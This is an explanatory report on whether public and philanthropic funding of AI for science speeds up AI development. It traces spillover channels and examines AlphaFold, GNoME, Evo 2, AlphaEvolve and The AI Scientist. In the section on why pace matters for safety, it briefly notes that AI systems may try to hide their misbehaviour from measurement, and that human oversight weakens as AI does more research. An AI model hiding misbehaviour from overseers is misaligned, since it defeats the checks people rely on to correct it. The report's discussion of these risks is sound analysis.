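# Does public and philanthropic funding of AI for science speed up AI itself?

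## What AI-for-science programs pay for, and what spillover means

An AI-for-science program is a funding effort whose stated purpose is to use artificial intelligence to make scientific discoveries. Governments and philanthropists run these programs in fields from astronomy to drug design. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, natural scientists published about 80,150 AI-related papers in 2025, 26% more than in 2024.

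AI research is itself a science, and much of it consists of reading papers, writing code and running experiments on computers. A funder that pays for an AI that can do research may therefore also be paying for AI that improves AI. A foundation that wants new antibiotics may have no view on how fast AI should advance, or may want it to advance more slowly. Either way, it has reason to ask whether its grant also speeds up AI.

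### Four kinds of purchase

The oldest kind of purchase is data and the instruments that produce it. For example, the research group Polymathic AI and its university partners recently assembled the Multimodal Universe, about 100 terabytes of astronomical observations. Programs also pay for specialised models, each trained for one scientific task. NASA, IBM and the University of Alabama in Huntsville built one called Surya, which forecasts space weather using data from a NASA solar observatory.

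General research agents, which are newer, are AI systems that carry out research steps (reading, planning, coding, analysing) in many fields. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) puts around £10 million a year into AI-enabled science, and its *AI in Science* page prominently features "AI Scientists", systems meant to conduct a whole research project without continuous human intervention. The last kind of purchase is the autonomous laboratory, where software chooses experiments and robots run them. In ChemAgents, from the University of Science and Technology of China and partners, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 controls a robotic platform that synthesises compounds and optimises the process.

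Some of these are much closer to AI research than others. Surya has 366 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and is useless for writing software. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, have pursued larger models, but larger models aren't always better for this kind of work. Stanford HAI reports that a genomics model with 200 million parameters outperformed one with 40 billion. Academic and government institutions produce most AI models for science, while industry dominates general-purpose AI. General research agents fall into both categories, because their builders usually start from a language model that a company has already trained.

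### How a language model becomes a research agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it cannot run a program or look up a measurement. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Some researchers call this a harness, which *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) defines as the prompts, tools, memory mechanisms and control logic that support the model.

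*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold as a loop. The scaffold sends the model the context, which is the goal and what has happened so far. The model replies with text that may include a request to use a tool, such as a search query or a few lines of code. The scaffold executes the request, adds the result to the context and sends everything back for another round. It also handles permissions and compresses the context when it grows too long. With enough rounds, an agent can read a literature, fit a statistical model and draft the paper. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "AI scientist" for agents that generate hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out research from end to end with minimal human supervision.

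Very little of this loop is specific to any one science. In an agent for chemists, the chemistry is mostly in the instructions and the databases the agent can access. If developers replace those with a machine-learning problem and some computing time, the rest of the scaffold still works.

Rank and colleagues tested how well general-purpose coding agents handle that sort of problem. They gave each agent a small, raw language model, one GPU (the kind of chip on which developers train AI), ten hours and internet access, and asked it to raise the model's score on a given test. The agents got no starter code or suggested strategy. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 assembled about 203,000 training examples and hit a time limit. It cut the set to 20,000, fixed a software error, trained again on 30,000 and raised the small model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3%. The run took nine hours and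 twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees. Across all the tests, the best agent of early 2026 averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions that the small models' own developers had tuned. Those agents are now several generations old, but they could already do part of an AI researcher's job without having been designed for it.

A charity can afford to build a scaffold but generally not to train a frontier model, so it matters how much of an agent's ability comes from each. The evidence is mixed. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Anthropic's scaffold and the open-source one. A scaffold tuned to one model may also lose its value when the next model is released.

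### AI R&D, spillover and the counterfactual

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This includes collecting data, inventing algorithms and training procedures, designing better chips and making new tools for models to use. It excludes drug discovery and materials science. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly to include safety and security research. The narrower definition is more useful for funding questions because the broader one groups capabilities and safety research together, which hides the comparison between them. Here, AI R&D therefore means the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper.

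A capabilities spillover is an advance in AI R&D that results from spending meant for something else. Its effect is easy to overstate, because the advance might have happened anyway. Suppose a charity's engineers publish a better way for agents to manage their memory, and a frontier developer adopts it in March. If the developer's own staff would have found the same method in June, the charity's spending made one component available three months earlier. Those three months are the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with the spending and what would have happened without it.

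The research organisation Forethought considers this problem from the perspective of people who want to speed up a technology. According to its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a grant may just displace work that the market would have paid for anyway, although the market might take a year or two to adjust. The grant makes more difference where commercial incentives are weak. The same reasoning is mildly reassuring for someone worried about spillover, because demand for coding agents is enormous and a few million pounds of public money should shift their development very little.

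### Six channels

Spillover happens through several channels, which a hypothetical program helps distinguish. In this example, a foundation spends $40 million over four years on AI that searches for better battery electrolytes, the materials that carry charge between a battery's terminals.

Methods are the most direct channel. The foundation's team has few measurements to learn from, so it devises a training technique that gets more out of each one, and a frontier developer applies the technique to language models. How often this happens depends on how general the technique is. A shortcut that exploits the geometry of molecules doesn't improve a chatbot. Methods also move from AI research into science. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind's work on controlling fusion plasma drew on a newly released reinforcement-learning algorithm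 (one that learns by trial and reward).

Tools can also spill over. The foundation's scaffold can read papers, launch simulations and check the results, and a startup uses it for machine-learning experiments instead. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists the parts of AI R&D where agents already work: machine-learning engineering, low-level GPU code, algorithm discovery and scaffold design. An agent built for chemistry might even be more productive in AI research than in chemistry, because a computer can verify many of the results. Tomašev and colleagues expect automated science to advance fastest in fields where this is possible, since physical testing stays slow and expensive.

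Spillover through hardware is slower. The foundation buys a cluster of GPUs for its simulations, and after the grant ends the host university rents the machines to an AI company. Or the search for electrolytes turns up a material that makes chips run cooler, and some years later a manufacturer uses it.

People take what they have learned to their next jobs. The program teaches a dozen young chemists to build AI agents, and three of them then take jobs at frontier AI developers.

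Spillover through data and training tasks is easy to overlook. To test its agent, the foundation's team writes 500 research problems that a computer can score. A developer can then train a model on those problems, using the score as the reward. In *Scientist World*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) did all of this for AI research. Their software turned 1,000 AI papers into runnable tasks. On a sample of ten tasks, AI agents beat the reproduced version of the paper's method in 84% of attempts when they started from that method, and in 74% when they had to design their own from scratch. Lu and colleagues then trained a small model on the records of earlier attempts and had a stronger model carry out its ideas on ten held-out papers. The median score of those ideas rose from 41 to 106, on a scale where 0 matches the paper's method and 100 is roughly the level of frontier models.

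Tasks from chemistry might not teach a model to do AI research so directly, and developers have other sources of training tasks. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, one employee of a frontier developer reported using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments. A charity's 500 problems would add little unless they contained expert knowledge that the developer could not easily get elsewhere.

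The sixth channel is private investment. Newspapers cover the electrolyte agent, and investors put $300 million into a company that sells research agents. Economists call it crowding in when public or philanthropic money attracts private money to the same work. This channel has no natural ceiling, since the private sum can be many times the grant. It is also the hardest to attribute to any one grant, because investors have many other reasons to invest in AI.

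Spillover can also be negative. If the foundation hires four engineers away from a frontier developer, or buys chips that are in short supply, it slows AI R&D a little. Forethought expects this slowdown and the hype from a new application to roughly offset each other when the application is peripheral to core AI progress, as with automated negotiation tools. It treats the automation of research differently, because automating research in one area may help to automate it in another. By that reasoning, an agent that researches electrolytes deserves more scrutiny than a model of electrolytes.

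### Why the pace matters for safety

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. People who worry about advanced AI want that work finished, or at least far along, before AI systems become capable of great harm, and faster AI R&D leaves less time to do it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that at today's pace dangerously capable systems are eight years away and the alignment methods they require are six years away, a margin of two years. If research agents double the speed of AI R&D but speed up alignment research by only a fifth, the systems arrive in four years and the methods in five. If the agents double the speed of both, the methods still arrive first, but the margin shrinks to one year.

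Chan and colleagues argue that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour. Agents do well on tasks that can be scored automatically, and a model's accuracy is far easier to score than its honesty. Chan and colleagues add that laws, institutions and workers adapt at their own speed, however fast research moves. Toner and colleagues also worry about oversight, because as AI systems do more of the research, people understand less of it and have less time to check it.

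Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about whether automating AI R&D will make progress accelerate sharply or level out early, and a shortage of computing power could limit any speed-up. Research agents could also do alignment research or help build defences against the misuse of AI. Delaying AI-for-science work would also delay new medicines and materials.

### Differential technological development

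The idea of favouring some technologies over others for safety goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that bans have limits, because a technology with large commercial potential will probably get built, and a single breach could be fatal for the most dangerous ones. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and potentially the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for example, vaccines and sensors would come before biological weapons.

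Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth speeding up included superintelligence. He argued that its dangers had to be faced at some point and that having it early would reduce other risks. Many people who now use the concept want AI capabilities to come later relative to safety, so people can agree on the principle and still disagree about which technologies to speed up or delay. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, set out a similar approach for synthetic biology and AI, using low-emission energy as their example of the timing of technologies reducing harm.

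For AI, one version of the strategy is to speed up selected uses of AI models without working on the underlying models. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue for this in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, the piece that Forethought's appendices belong to. They recommend, among other projects, curating datasets for automating alignment research. They favour acceleration partly because a single funder can act alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need everyone's consent.

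Whether that works for AI-for-science money depends on how much the spending adds to AI R&D beyond the advances that would have happened anyway, and on whether a funder can choose what to buy, and on what terms, so that safety research gains more than capabilities do. This applies to AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's protein-structure model) as much as to the Genesis Mission (a US government program). A program with large spillover could still be worth funding if its grant terms made the gains favor safety. If the spillover is large and no terms can direct it, the funder can only choose whether to spend the money.

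## Protein and materials models: AlphaFold and GNoME

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, which predicts crystals, are Google DeepMind's best-known scientific models. Google paid to build both, but both depend on databases that governments funded for decades. They are a useful first case because Google also trains general AI, and enough years have passed for any spillover to show up.

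### AlphaFold 2 and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000, according to Griffin and colleagues. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids, usually in minutes.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The user supplies the sequence, and search software finds related proteins from other organisms and aligns their sequences. The alignment helps predict the shape because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that vary together are probably close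 together. If experimenters have already solved the structure of a similar protein, the software can add it to the input.

The network keeps two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for the relation between every pair of amino acids. It passes them through 48 blocks, where they update each other. Some updates work on triangles of amino acids, because the distances between them have to be consistent (if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C). A second stage treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece and moves and rotates the pieces into place. The network then runs again on its own output to refine it. It produces a position for every atom except the hydrogens and a confidence score for each amino acid.

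CASP is a blind test of protein structure prediction that uses structures experimenters have solved but not yet released. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

To learn this, the network needed many examples of sequences with known structures, which came from the Protein Data Bank. According to the US National Science Foundation's *Protein Data Bank*, Brookhaven National Laboratory opened the archive in 1971 with seven structures. The foundation began funding it in 1975, and the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) joined in 1989. It now holds more than 230,000 structures. DeepMind trained the network on those released by April 2018, used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, and then trained again on a mixture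 of real structures and confident predictions. This second round of training helped considerably, but it required a network that was already accurate from training on the public data.

The Protein Data Bank costs far less to run than it did to fill. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* puts federal support for the core operations of the US data center, RCSB PDB, at $49.4 million through 2028. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2021) reports that the NIH gave more than $5 billion to the American scientists behind some 50,000 of the structures, and RCSB PDB cites a 2017 estimate that recreating the whole archive would cost $12 billion. By comparison, DeepMind trained AlphaFold in about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, though that leaves out salaries and all the earlier experiments.

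The public contribution to AlphaFold was large and probably indispensable. According to Rutgers, the Nobel laureates whose work relied on the Protein Data Bank have said so too. But nobody who funded protein crystallography in 1975 was trying to advance AI. Whether their funding did so anyway depends on what AlphaFold contributed to other AI systems.

### GNoME and its disputed crystals

GNoME predicts whether a crystal is stable, meaning that its atoms can't reach a lower energy by separating into other compounds. The lowest-energy compounds form a boundary called the convex hull, and materials scientists look for new candidates on or below it.

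Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, began with about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, an open, US government-funded database led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They trained graph networks, which represent a crystal as linked atoms, to predict the crystal's energy. They then generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and used the networks to filter out those predicted to be unstable. They checked the remaining candidates with density functional theory, a slower method that calculates energies from quantum physics, and used the results, including the failures, as training data for the next round.

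After six rounds, the share of proposals that passed the physics check had risen from under 6% to over 80%. In a second version of the search, which started from chemical formulas alone, the share rose from under 3% to 33%.

The search found 2.2 million crystals that looked stable compared with everything already in the databases. Many were no longer stable when compared with one another, so 381,000 remained on the convex hull after the team added them all. Experimenters had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. DeepMind announced the work in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), and chemists objected to the word "discovered".

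Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Their main complaint is that GNoME gives atoms fixed positions in crystals where they would probably mix at random. One entry combines terbium and samarium with selenium and oxygen, and gives each metal its own positions. Because the two metals have the same charge and nearly the same size, they would almost certainly mix at random in a real furnace, producing a variant of a structure that chemists already know. The physics calculation doesn't account for this because it describes crystals at absolute zero, where there is no heat to favor mixing. They picked ten entries at random from the database and found a known analogue for all ten. They also counted 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive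 elements that don't occur naturally in usable amounts.

Ten is a small sample, but a broader estimate supports the same conclusion. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on experimental structures to predict from a chemical formula whether a crystal will be disordered, with different elements sharing the same positions. It labelled 80–84% of GNoME's crystals as probably disordered. This figure is rough because GNoME's formulas are very different from those in the training data. Jakob and colleagues still call such databases invaluable.

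*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) reports a more favourable estimate. Its own classifier rated 347,833 of 554,054 GNoME structures as possible to synthesise, and 17 matched crystals that experimenters had recently made. But the classifier can't handle mixed positions, so the estimate doesn't address the chemists' main complaint. GNoME's novelty seems to lie in its combinations of elements. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) found that, in a curated set of 5,000 entries that may not be representative, only 3.6% used a set of elements that appears in the experimental record since 1980, while 76.8% followed a familiar ratio of atoms.

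Laboratory tests of predicted crystals have gone badly, though few have tested GNoME's specifically. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) chose 16 targets from three databases, including GNoME, and made seven in three days, but earlier papers had already reported six of the seven. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) tried to make 34 compounds from other databases. Three were new and formed an ordered structure that a database had listed as stable.

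In 2023, the builders of an autonomous laboratory reported 41 new compounds, from targets they had cross-checked against DeepMind's data. Another group reexamined the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds were new. The builders later revised the count to 36 and explained that by "new" they had meant new to their own platform.

GNoME's output is best understood as a very long list of hypotheses. The crystals it predicts have to exist and do something useful before they can improve chips and, through them, AI.

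### What reached general AI

Methods are the easiest of the possible channels to trace, and most methods moved from general AI into science. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, the central operation of the transformer, which Google researchers had invented for translating language. It also uses a training technique from Google's language model BERT, in which the network fills in deliberately hidden parts of the input. AlphaFold 2 was retrained on its own predictions, which resembles a technique from image recognition. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, replaced the stage that moves rigid pieces with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in image generators.

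Few ideas seem to have passed from protein and materials models to language models. AlphaFold's most original parts deal with geometry, such as keeping the distances between three points consistent, and text has no such distances. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists the design changes that had given consistent gains in large language models, including more efficient forms of attention, better ways of encoding word order, and layers that activate only part of the network at a time. None came from protein or materials models. Frontier developers keep many design details secret, so they may have borrowed ideas without publishing the fact, but there is no sign of this. GNoME's predictions did improve steadily with more data, but by 2023 language model developers already knew that their own models did the same.

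The data was also used mostly within science. AlphaFold's predicted structures helped train AlphaProteo, a DeepMind model that designs proteins, as Griffin and colleagues describe.

It is harder to judge whether these projects sped up AI through the people who worked on them. Oriol Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who co-authored the AlphaFold paper, later took senior roles in Google's work on its general Gemini models. Both had worked on general AI before AlphaFold, so they look more like general AI researchers who helped with a biology project than biology researchers who moved into general AI. GNoME's co-leader Ekin Dogus Cubuk later co-founded Periodic Labs, a startup with an automated laboratory.

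These models could have a larger effect on AI through money and prestige. AlphaFold won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, a year after a Lasker Award, one of the top prizes in medicine. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits decades of experimental structural biology along with DeepMind, but a company can use a Nobel Prize to recruit and lobby in ways a public archive can't. Griffin and colleagues, all writing for DeepMind, cite AlphaFold while urging governments to do more for AI in science. They also note that recent breakthroughs have led to many startups in protein design and materials. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, raised $600 million in 2025.

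Most of that startup money pays for biology and chemistry, though. Google was already rich and had strong commercial reasons to build general AI, and the success of chatbots gave it a far more urgent one. AlphaFold's prestige probably helped DeepMind a little, but nobody has measured how much.

### Evo, the harder example

The Arc Institute, a philanthropically funded research organisation in California, built the genome model Evo 2 with partners. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that they trained it on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Much like a language model, it learns to predict the next letter. It can read up to a million letters at once, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*.

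That length pushed the project into general AI research. Attention compares every position in a sequence with every other, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Convolution takes less computation because it slides a filter along the sequence, and a short filter combines each position only with its neighbors. Evo 2's architecture, StripedHyena 2, uses short, medium and long filters, with a few attention layers in between.

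Evo 2's architecture, StripedHyena 2, grew out of language modelling. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) introduced the original design as a language model without attention that matched a GPT-style model using 20% less computation. Michael Poli and Stefano Massaroli worked on both designs, and by the second they were affiliated with Liquid AI, a company that sells language models. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent part of a sabbatical at Arc working on the architecture problem. He then returned to OpenAI.

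Ku and colleagues present StripedHyena 2 as an advance in language-model architecture, with Evo 2 as the motivating example. They report that at 40 billion parameters, StripedHyena 2 trains 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than an optimised transformer. They also compared smaller models on DNA using perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters that remain plausible as the next one. Random guessing among DNA's four letters would score 4, while the attention-only version scored 3.09 and the best mixture of filters 2.83. They published the training software too, so others could adopt both the methods and the tools.

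The genome project also let Arc's scientists test an unusual architecture at a scale few academic teams get. NVIDIA gave them access to 2,000 of its H100 GPUs, and Asimov Press estimates that the project used about 150 times as much computing as AlphaFold.

Whether language models then benefited is less clear. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes Liquid AI's small language models, whose architecture resembles Evo 2's and consists mostly of short convolutions with some attention layers. But Liquid AI chose this design through an automated search for what ran well on real devices, and found that long convolutions added nothing once a few attention layers were present. Long convolutions are the part of StripedHyena 2 meant to connect distant parts of a genome. The short ones go back to the 2023 language work, so Liquid AI might well have built much the same model without Evo. Ku and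 colleagues also concede that earlier hybrids had struggled to displace transformers. Their own design does best on sequences of single characters, such as DNA, whereas most language models read text in larger chunks.

Evo's spillover is therefore more plausible than AlphaFold's, but it still looks modest. Although both models serve biology, Evo's team needed a better way to train large sequence models, which is a problem that frontier developers share. A funder could ask whether a project faces such a shared problem before approving a grant.

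### Narrow tools as an alternative to general AI

AlphaFold's small spillover into AI itself supports a more ambitious claim, that society could have much of what it wants from AI without building general AI at all. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, argues for this in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and that developers could refuse to combine them and still build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold is a good example, because it is superb at one task, can't do any other, and takes no actions.

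One reply is that general-purpose AI models increasingly operate narrow tools. In the Virtual Lab, which Swanson, Zou and colleagues published in 2025, language-model agents used a version of AlphaFold and other specialised software to design small antibodies against variants of the COVID-19 virus. ChemAgents uses a language model to control a chemistry robot. Each good narrow tool makes such agents more useful, which gives laboratories another reason to buy the agents.

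General agents may also replace some of the tools, or the teams that make them. The coding agents that Rank and colleagues tested could already assemble data and train a small model in under ten hours. If agents learn to do that for proteins, a laboratory could have one build a specialised model when needed. General AI would then produce the narrow models, and Aguirre's alternative would appeal less to funders.

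For now, specialised models still have advantages. In Stanford HAI's report, a genomics model with 200 million parameters beat one with 40 billion, probably Evo 2, so a specialised model can beat a broader one even within genomics. Jakob and colleagues' disorder classifier, a small network that takes only a chemical formula as input, was right 90% of the time on held-out data. Di Gianluca and colleagues compared its scores with their furnace results. Ten targets had come out as disordered versions of the prediction, and the classifier gave nine of them a probability of disorder above 0.5. It gave the three new compounds the group made 0.20 or less.

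None of these results compares a specialised model with the strongest general models of late 2026, so they don't show that the lead will last. Narrow models may keep their advantage in cost for longer than their advantage in accuracy. GNoME's networks had to screen more than a billion candidates, and having a general agent reason about each one would be far too expensive. An agent would do better to run the narrow model and study the few hundred best results. The scientific tools that Aguirre wants would then still have a role, but there would also still be demand for general AI.

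## Agents that improve AI as well as science: AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist

AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist are general research agents built by two companies, Google DeepMind and the Tokyo startup Sakana AI respectively. This section covers them because they show most directly how an agent built for discovery can improve AI itself. Any spillover from AlphaFold to AI had to be indirect, through ideas, people or prestige from biology. AlphaEvolve uses the same loop to work on mathematics and on the software that trains Google's Gemini models. The AI Scientist does research on machine learning, and some public and charitable money helped pay for it.

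### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and selection. The user has to supply a description of the problem, a program that already works (however crudely), and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

The software then picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt along with their scores. A language model replies with edits to the parent. The software applies the edits, runs the new program through the evaluator and stores the result. The best programs become parents in later rounds. In 2025 the edits came from two Gemini models, a fast one that produced many suggestions and a stronger one that produced fewer but better ones.

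The database keeps the top-scoring programs and also programs that differ from them, because otherwise the search could get stuck on variations of a single idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the loop to encryption code, explains that selection balances a program's score against diversity in traits such as length and complexity. The evaluator can also start with easy tests and drop programs that fail them, which saves computing time.

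Language models often make plausible mistakes, but in AlphaEvolve a mistaken program scores badly and isn't used to generate new ones. This only works if the evaluator is sound, and writing a sound one can be hard. Most of the mathematics experiments took hours to set up, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months discovering constraints they hadn't written down and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

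AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which DeepMind built in 2023 to make mathematical discoveries. FunSearch could change 10 to 20 lines of code, needed millions of suggestions from small language models, and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of suggestions, and does better with stronger models. When Novikov and colleagues limited it to a single small model, or removed the evolutionary loop, its results on a mathematics problem got worse. Within two years of FunSearch, its successor was speeding up the training of language models. Google paid for both, but a science tool funded by a charity could also lead to one that speeds up AI.

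### The same loop for spheres and chips

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, as anyone can check with seven identical coins. In 11 dimensions the number is unknown, and the best known arrangement before AlphaEvolve had 592 spheres.

The evaluator for this kind of problem can be very short. It runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting object obeys the rules, and returns a score. DeepMind often had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for an arrangement, instead of writing out the arrangement directly. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and started from the best arrangement found so far. AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

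A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip. One of the most important kernels in AI multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. The tables are too big for the chip to process at once, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the tables, the chip's memory and the operations that come before and after. Engineers usually write a rule to choose the tile size, or have software try many sizes each time the shapes change.

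DeepMind asked AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that sets the tiles. The evaluator ran the kernel on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and timed it. The team collected table shapes from real users, then used half of them to search for a better rule and the other half to test whether that rule worked on new shapes. Changing the tiles doesn't change the mathematical operation, so a bad rule could make the multiplication slower but couldn't make the result wrong.

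The loop needs a program it can change and a score it can raise. Arranging spheres and reducing a program's running time are both problems that provide these, as do many others in mathematics and computing.

AlphaEvolve sped up the Gemini kernel by improving its tiling, without changing the multiplication itself. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying a 1969 method takes. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, but the kernel's speedup didn't come from this discovery. A funder who looks only at whether an agent's discoveries are useful for AI could therefore miss most of the spillover, which may come from using the agent to improve AI directly.

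### How a 23% speed-up becomes a 1% saving

The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new tiling rule than with the engineers' rule, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. The reduction in training time is smaller because training involves much more than this one kernel.

A kernel that is 23% faster does the same work in 1/1.23, or about 81%, of the original time, a saving of about 19%. If that saving cuts total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time (0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 0.053).

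By Amdahl's law, if one part of a job takes a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the total time falls by a fraction *f* × (1 − 1/*s*). Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5% of Gemini's training time. Making the improved kernel another 23% faster would save less than the first speedup did, about 0.8%, because the kernel now takes up a smaller share of the total.

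A training run that would have taken 100 days now takes 99. This is worth having for a company that spends enormous sums on computing, but new models arrive hardly any sooner. A larger effect would require improvements to many parts of training. For example, twenty savings of 1% would compound to about 18%. AlphaEvolve makes this easier because it reduced the work of optimising a kernel from several months of engineering to days (or from weeks to days, according to the announcement). But engineers will start with the parts that offer the largest savings, so the twentieth saving will probably be harder to find than the first.

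Google also reports a gain in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still partly free, which wastes the spare processing power. AlphaEvolve improved the rule that ranks machines for each incoming job, testing candidate rules in a simulator built on past workloads. The resulting rule is a few lines long and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide. That gain is spread across everything Google runs, including search and email, so only part of it goes to AI.

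AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32% on one GPU configuration. This speedup saves computing when a trained model is used, not during training.

In a chip design result reported in 2025, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues add that software used later in the design process independently caught the same redundancy. Google would have had the improvement anyway, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier. Google DeepMind's announcement does not mention that the later software also caught the redundancy.

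### What AlphaEvolve did next

In December 2025, Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, describes it as a regular tool for designing TPUs. In the update, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, says that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit so counterintuitive and efficient that Google put it directly into the next generation of chips. The update doesn't report how much faster or cheaper the chips became. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing cache (a computer's fast temporary storage) in two days, a job that had taken people months.

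The scientific results are more varied. AlphaEvolve suggested circuits for Google's quantum processor that had a tenth of the error of earlier circuits, and it helped mathematicians, including Terence Tao, solve problems posed by Paul Erdős. It reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. In a power-grid problem, it raised the share of cases where a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

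Several of these scientific uses were AI engineering. The genetics result came from improving DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and the power-grid result from improving another neural network. The software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make models of the forces between atoms about four times faster to train and run. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Science increasingly relies on machine-learning models, so an agent that is good at improving scientific software will often be good at improving AI software too. A funder can choose which problems to pay for, but would struggle to improve an agent's skill with scientific software without also improving its skill with AI software.

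Safety research can use the same loop if its results can be scored. Google DeepMind lists safety mitigations for frontier models among AlphaEvolve's applications but gives no figures for them, so the benefit can't be compared with the gains in chips and training.

### The AI Scientist

AlphaEvolve works on a problem defined by a person. The AI Scientist was an attempt to automate the rest of the research process, from choosing an idea to reviewing the finished paper. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) examined more than 50 systems from 2022 to 2025 and found that most were good at only two or three of six stages of research. It credits the first version of The AI Scientist with joining the stages into a fully autonomous loop that produced papers.

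Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced that version in *The AI Scientist*. It began with a small experiment that already worked, such as code that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. A larger language model suggested ways to extend the experiment and rated each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searched a database of published papers and discarded ideas too similar to existing work.

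A coding assistant called Aider edited the program and ran up to five rounds of experiments, taking notes after each. If an experiment crashed or ran out of time, Aider received the error message and could try again up to four times. Aider then made the charts and wrote the paper section by section, and the software looked up papers to cite. Another language-model agent reviewed the paper using the guidelines of a leading machine-learning conference.

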